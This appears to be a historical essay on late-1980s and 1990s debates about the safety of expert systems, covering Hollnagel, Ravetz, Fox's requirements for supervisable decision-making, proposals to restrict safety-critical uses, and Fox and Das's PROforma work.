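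In January 1990 the BBC's *The Experts' Expert* (1990) covered expert systems in police work, medicine, chemical plants and the armed forces. A week later the BBC's *Computers Can't Go Wrong, Can They?* (1990) covered ordinary software in aircraft, pacemakers and nuclear power stations, and reported that software had no safety standards and that lives might already have been lost. Nancy Leveson, a software safety researcher at the University of California, and John Cullyer, a professor at Warwick, appeared in both programmes. Expert systems were therefore being introduced before engineers had agreed how to make conventional programs safe.

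Nicholls agreed that expert systems could contain all the usual programming errors, but thought their failures would probably have much more serious effects. In *Book reviews* he explained that an expert could add errors of judgement, which were subtler than the errors programmers knew how to find. People also had only an imperfect idea of what it meant for such a program to be correct. This argument is strong because ordinary debugging would not catch the fitter's out-of-date figure of 80 °C.

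Nicholls also objected to the working party's language. Although its report warned readers against misplaced faith in a system's wisdom, it wrote of systems that could "reason", "contemplate", "explain" and "justify". The working party immediately called this a wishful list, but Nicholls thought the damage was done. He remembered opponents of AI arguing, at the time of the Lighthill report (a hostile British review of the field published in 1973), that people should regard these programs as just another form of automation. Rosenberg had a related worry about programs that accepted ordinary English, because users would credit them with more understanding than their designers had supplied.

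Specialists met in Copenhagen in May 1988 for a one-day seminar on safety and risks in the use of expert systems, where they discussed what was peculiar to these systems. Erik Hollnagel edited the papers as *The Reliability of Expert Systems* (1989). One passage states the problem as "we want them to do perfectly things that we don't really understand." Jerome Ravetz of the Council for Science and Society reviewed the book in *Book reviews* and took this as its central paradox.

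Hollnagel listed ways in which an expert system could increase the risks it was supposed to reduce. J. Robert Taylor discussed expert systems for the safety of industrial plants. He thought that people could manage at most a few hundred rules, and that these might cover only one or a few components of a large plant. A company that wanted advice on the whole plant would therefore need either many separate systems, which might give conflicting advice, or one system too large to manage.

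XCON was many times larger, but Digital was already replacing it because its rules were hard to change. ELEKTRA's safety checker is a better comparison, since it did safety work and its prototype stayed within Taylor's limit.

Another contributor, Didier Dubois, applied mathematical methods for handling uncertainty, including fuzzy sets, which allow something to belong partly to a category. He acknowledged that these methods could not handle some problems, such as combining conflicting inferred facts or justifying how one piece of evidence reinforces another. MYCIN's certainty factors had run into both, and Ravetz observed that expert systems constantly face such problems when working with real data.

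Ravetz concluded that formal methods had to work together with craft skill, which people build up through long experience and can only partly pass on. He saw Hollnagel's list of five types of failure as a product of that skill, a master craftsman's guide to common pitfalls. He thought all engineering needed both, so he considered expert systems an acute case of an old problem. Companies bought the programs to replace scarce know-how, but if Ravetz was right, they needed more of it to judge whether the programs were reliable.

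Ravetz found the book illuminating but not surprising, and wondered whether knowledge engineers needed its paradoxes when they had got by for so long without them. He also criticised the engineers because only a minority had spoken out in public against "Star Wars", the missile shield, which he called a gargantuan expert system. That description was loose, since the official panel on the shield's software did not expect AI to produce the program, but his complaint about the engineers' silence does not depend on it.

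### Whether a person in charge was enough

Most of these writers wanted a person to make the decision. In Tebbutt's account of the Council's report, a good expert system guides and assists people without taking away their autonomy and responsibility, and works best when the user is an expert in the same field. A Citizens Advice worker would often lack that expertise, the difficulty Woods had described in 1985.

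The BBC's film on expert systems featured BP's chemical complex at Grangemouth in Scotland, where a program advised staff on how to produce butadiene more efficiently. The film raised the question of whether the program was advising or controlling a potentially dangerous plant, and Cullyer discussed how anyone could certify such a system as safe.

Rosenberg used the example of an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in July 1988. The ship had some of the most advanced electronics in the world, but he wrote that they had been unable to tell the airliner from a much smaller fighter, or to establish that it was not descending to attack. The US Navy's investigation, however, found that the ship's system had recorded the aircraft climbing, while members of the crew had reported that it was descending. The system was not an expert system, but the case complicates the argument for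 keeping a human in charge, because it shows that people under stress can make the wrong decision even when the information on the screen is correct.

Trappl had expected military software to cause different problems. Nobody could remove every error from such complicated programs, and in battle there would be too little time to correct even an obviously wrong action. An opponent who knew a system's rules and had faster computers could also predict its behaviour more easily than a human commander's.

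Tebbutt thought people had done worse than computers in forecasting the great storm of October 1987 in England. He believed that computers had predicted the storm and that human forecasters had not believed the prediction. Even if he was wrong about the storm, a rule that a person must always decide does not stop that person from wrongly rejecting good advice.

Fox (1990), in *Safe expert systems*, treated human control as something designers had to make possible. John Fox worked on medical AI at the Imperial Cancer Research Fund in London and edited the *Knowledge Engineering Review*. He wrote that concern was growing about catastrophic errors and, worse, about catastrophes whose causes nobody could establish. He gave no example of either. He cited the Council's report and the BBC film, in which he had appeared, as signs of this concern.

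A disaster is worse when its cause is unknown, because it can happen again. After a faulty dose, a hospital can correct the rule responsible only if somebody can identify it. If maintainers keep changing the rules, as they did with XCON, investigators who arrive six months later may be reading different rules from the ones the program used at the time. Even a saved list of the rules that applied would not show which other treatments the program evaluated or why it rejected them.

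Fox thought that the underlying fault lay in research. People in AI had concentrated on drawing conclusions from evidence and had paid too little attention to choosing what to do. Classical decision theory, by contrast, weighs the probability of each outcome against its cost. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that a pump bearing is worn. (The figures are invented.) Replacing the bearing costs £2,000, and letting a worn one seize costs £20,000. The expected cost of leaving the pump alone is

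0.3 × £20,000 = £6,000

The factory should therefore replace the bearing, even though it is probably sound. The theory can also show when to look for more evidence. If a quick and completely reliable oil test costs £100, and the factory replaces the bearing only if the test finds wear, the expected cost is

£100 + 0.3 × £2,000 = £700

Testing first is much the best choice. A program that reports only how strongly the evidence supports a worn bearing cannot work this out.

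But Fox did not think that decision theory was enough. Human experts are often poor at estimating probabilities, as Lehner and Adelman showed in a survey in the same issue of the journal, so knowledge engineers should not take an expert's figures at face value. Fox drew on the psychologist James Shanteau, who had found that experts are instead good at knowing what is relevant, when to make an exception and which decisions not to make. Classical decision theory covers little of this, because it starts after somebody has decided what the options are.

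Fox turned these strengths into two groups of requirements:

- **Performance.** The system must make good decisions even from poor data, judge how reliable its sources are and look for alternatives when necessary. It must recognise that a decision is needed and what kind it is, and change its goals as the situation develops.
- **Responsibility.** If a decision leads to an error, people must be able to establish why. A skilled supervisor should be able to overrule the system where this is practical and appropriate. People must also be able to examine the options, data, assumptions and conclusions, as well as the goal of the decision and the method behind it.

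The second group asks for much more than MYCIN's HOW command provided. But in the gentamicin case, a list of assumptions would have helped the doctor only if the builders had known they were assuming normal kidneys.

Fox's two groups also conflict to some extent. A program that changes its own goals during an emergency copes better with surprises, but it is harder for a supervisor to follow and harder to test in every case. Fox wanted programs that could start and schedule these steps autonomously. He responded to worries about autonomy by proposing to make the programs both more capable and easier to inspect.

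### Which uses to rule out

Others preferred to limit where the programs could be used. According to Fox, the Council's working party had called for restrictions on unsupervised or autonomous systems in safety-critical situations. Thomas went further and thought the report would have been much more authoritative if it had been possible to exclude safety-critical applications altogether. His only listed reference was a 1989 draft of an international standard for software in industrial safety.

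These proposals have different effects on an antibiotic adviser that a doctor consults and on ELEKTRA's safety checker, which blocks railway commands without waiting for a person:

| Proposal | Antibiotic adviser | ELEKTRA's checker |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict unsupervised systems in safety-critical work (the Council, according to Fox) | Allowed | Restricted |
| Exclude expert systems from safety-critical work (Thomas) | Excluded | Excluded |
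| Require decisions that people can examine and, where practical, overrule (Fox) | Allowed if the doctor can examine the reasoning | Allowed if engineers can trace its errors |

A restriction on unsupervised systems therefore applies to the checker, which is probably the safer of the two because it can only stop trains. It does not apply to the adviser, whose mistakes can affect a patient whenever a doctor is too busy to notice them. Thomas's exclusion would have been simpler to enforce, but it would have removed a program that protected passengers from another program's errors. Fox's requirements fit both cases better, but someone has to judge whether each system meets them.

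Geoffrey Pullum, a linguist whom Rosenberg quoted, thought that programs that accept ordinary English could be safe only if people used them to gather information and never to control other systems, because an untrained user cannot avoid phrases that turn out to be ambiguous. Hollnagel focused on the choice of task. He thought that expert systems did best in routine work that needed a lot of knowledge, and less well in the few dramatic cases that attracted attention.

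Hawkins feared that British industry, which had already lost jobs through being uncompetitive, would lose more if it failed to adopt expert systems, but he gave no estimate of the loss. He also complained that the working party had discussed mainly "public" systems, in fields such as health, education and law, and had ignored the "private" ones inside companies, which he expected to outnumber them by orders of magnitude. This distinction is useful for counting systems but does not separate the safe ones from the dangerous ones, since a private system in a chemical plant can affect everybody who lives nearby.

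Trappl and Rosenberg wanted researchers to police themselves. Trappl wanted them to consider the possible effects of their work before starting it, and said he would refuse to cooperate on some topics. Rosenberg thought researchers had a duty to tell the public what their work might lead to. Nicholls was less optimistic. He wrote that obeying the Council's warnings about control and presentation would reduce many of his fears, but that people might ignore the warnings in the rush to install new systems.

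### Fox and Das's *Safe and Sound*

Fox spent the following decade trying to turn his requirements into a method. In 2000 he and Subrata Das published *Safe and Sound: Artificial Intelligence in Hazardous Applications*. In *Safety in AI decision making and planning systems* (2001), Fox summarised the book for other researchers and argued that quality and safety were critical research issues for AI. He and Das had treated their work as safety-critical from the beginning because they worked in a cancer research institute on programs that doctors would use with patients.

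They chose logic programming because its mathematical basis could support some guarantees about a program's quality. They developed PROforma, a language for specifying how a program makes decisions and carries out plans, together with software for designing and testing applications. Before the program runs, a developer using such a language can write down the purpose of a decision, the possible treatments and the grounds for choosing among them. The design could then include much of the information that Fox had wanted supervisors to see in 1990.

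The book also covered the management of hazards, which followed from Fox's 1993 argument that a program could reason soundly and still be unsafe. He and Das combined reasoning, decision-making and planning in a single "agent", a program that can pursue goals over time. This moved further towards the autonomy that the Council had wanted to restrict, and they did not propose to keep AI out of dangerous work. Most of their examples came from medicine, but they expected the method to work in other fields.

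Companies did not take up the safety work as Fox had hoped. In *John Fox on AI safety*, a later interview with Muehlhauser, Fox recalled RED ("Rigorously Engineered Decisions"), an early 1990s project that aimed to make autonomous programs as trustworthy as people doing comparable tasks. He had assumed that AI developers would accept a duty of care, as the makers of drugs and medical equipment had to, but he now called this naive. Commercial suppliers had concentrated on winning and keeping customers, and he had come to believe that governments would probably need to regulate them much as they regulated drug companies.
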